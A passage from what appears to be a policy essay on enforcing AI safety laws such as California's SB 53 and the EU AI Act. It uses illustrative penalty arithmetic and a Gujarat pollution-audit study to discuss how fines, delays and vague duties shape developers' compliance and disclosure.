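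If the chance of discovery is 50% and the duty is worded clearly enough that the enforcer would find a breach 90% of the time, the chance of a finding is 45% and the expected penalty is $270 million. If the duty is so vague that the enforcer would find a breach only 20% of the time, those figures fall to 10% and $60 million. Skipping the review now has the lower expected cost, although the facts, the fine and the chance of discovery are the same. Vague wording may also help the company contest negligence, since it can argue that it followed a reasonable reading of the duty.

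These figures are invented, and they assume the maximum fine. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty for breaching even the clear duty would be only $27 million. But a finding against a company can also bring lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, which may cost more than the fine. The value of speed also differs between companies. According to The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee argued to Business Insider that only the leading developers are in a position to slow down.

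A delay can deter better than a small fine because it takes away what the company gained by not complying. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer could hold back certain actions until it complies in key areas. If skipping a one-week review led to at least a week's delay, the developer would gain nothing from skipping it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can go further and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is closer to the Pollution Control Board's power to cut off a plant's electricity than any American fine is.

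### When heavier penalties backfire

Raising the fines could make developers promise less. Because SB 53 and the Illinois Act hold developers to frameworks they write themselves, every exact promise adds to their legal risk. Suppose a framework contains 50 exact promises, and staff have a 2% chance of missing each one each year. The developer would average one violation a year (50 × 0.02), even if everyone were trying to comply. It might accept that if the fine were $1 million, but if the fine were $600 million, its lawyers would probably replace exact deadlines such as "within ten working days" with vague ones such as "in good time".

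Both Acts penalise a developer that doesn't publish a compliant framework, but the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each required subject, so a vague description could well be enough to comply. Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests that legal liability can influence what companies promise even when the fines are small, although the company gave other reasons for writing it.

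Some evidence from Gujarat suggests that penalties also discourage disclosure. In each year of the experiment, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit report, although the law threatened them with closure. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that didn't submit reports included especially dirty ones. They attribute this to the harsh penalties for very high readings, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to avoid producing a reading.

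This is a good argument against raising fines alone, particularly where developers write their own duties. It is weaker where the law sets the duty, because a company can't make a 72-hour reporting deadline vaguer by redrafting its framework. Companies also couldn't stay vague if the law required every framework to name the test results that would stop a release, and penalised developers that left them out. The more open companies would then no longer be the only ones taking the risk of making precise promises.

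Penalties could also favour companies that report their own lapses. If a reported lapse costs $1 million and a hidden one has a 20% chance of discovery, the fine for hiding it has to exceed $5 million before reporting is cheaper. That is above the maximum for a single violation in either state. If a reported lapse cost only $100,000, a fine of just over $500,000 for hiding it would be enough, and the present limits allow that.
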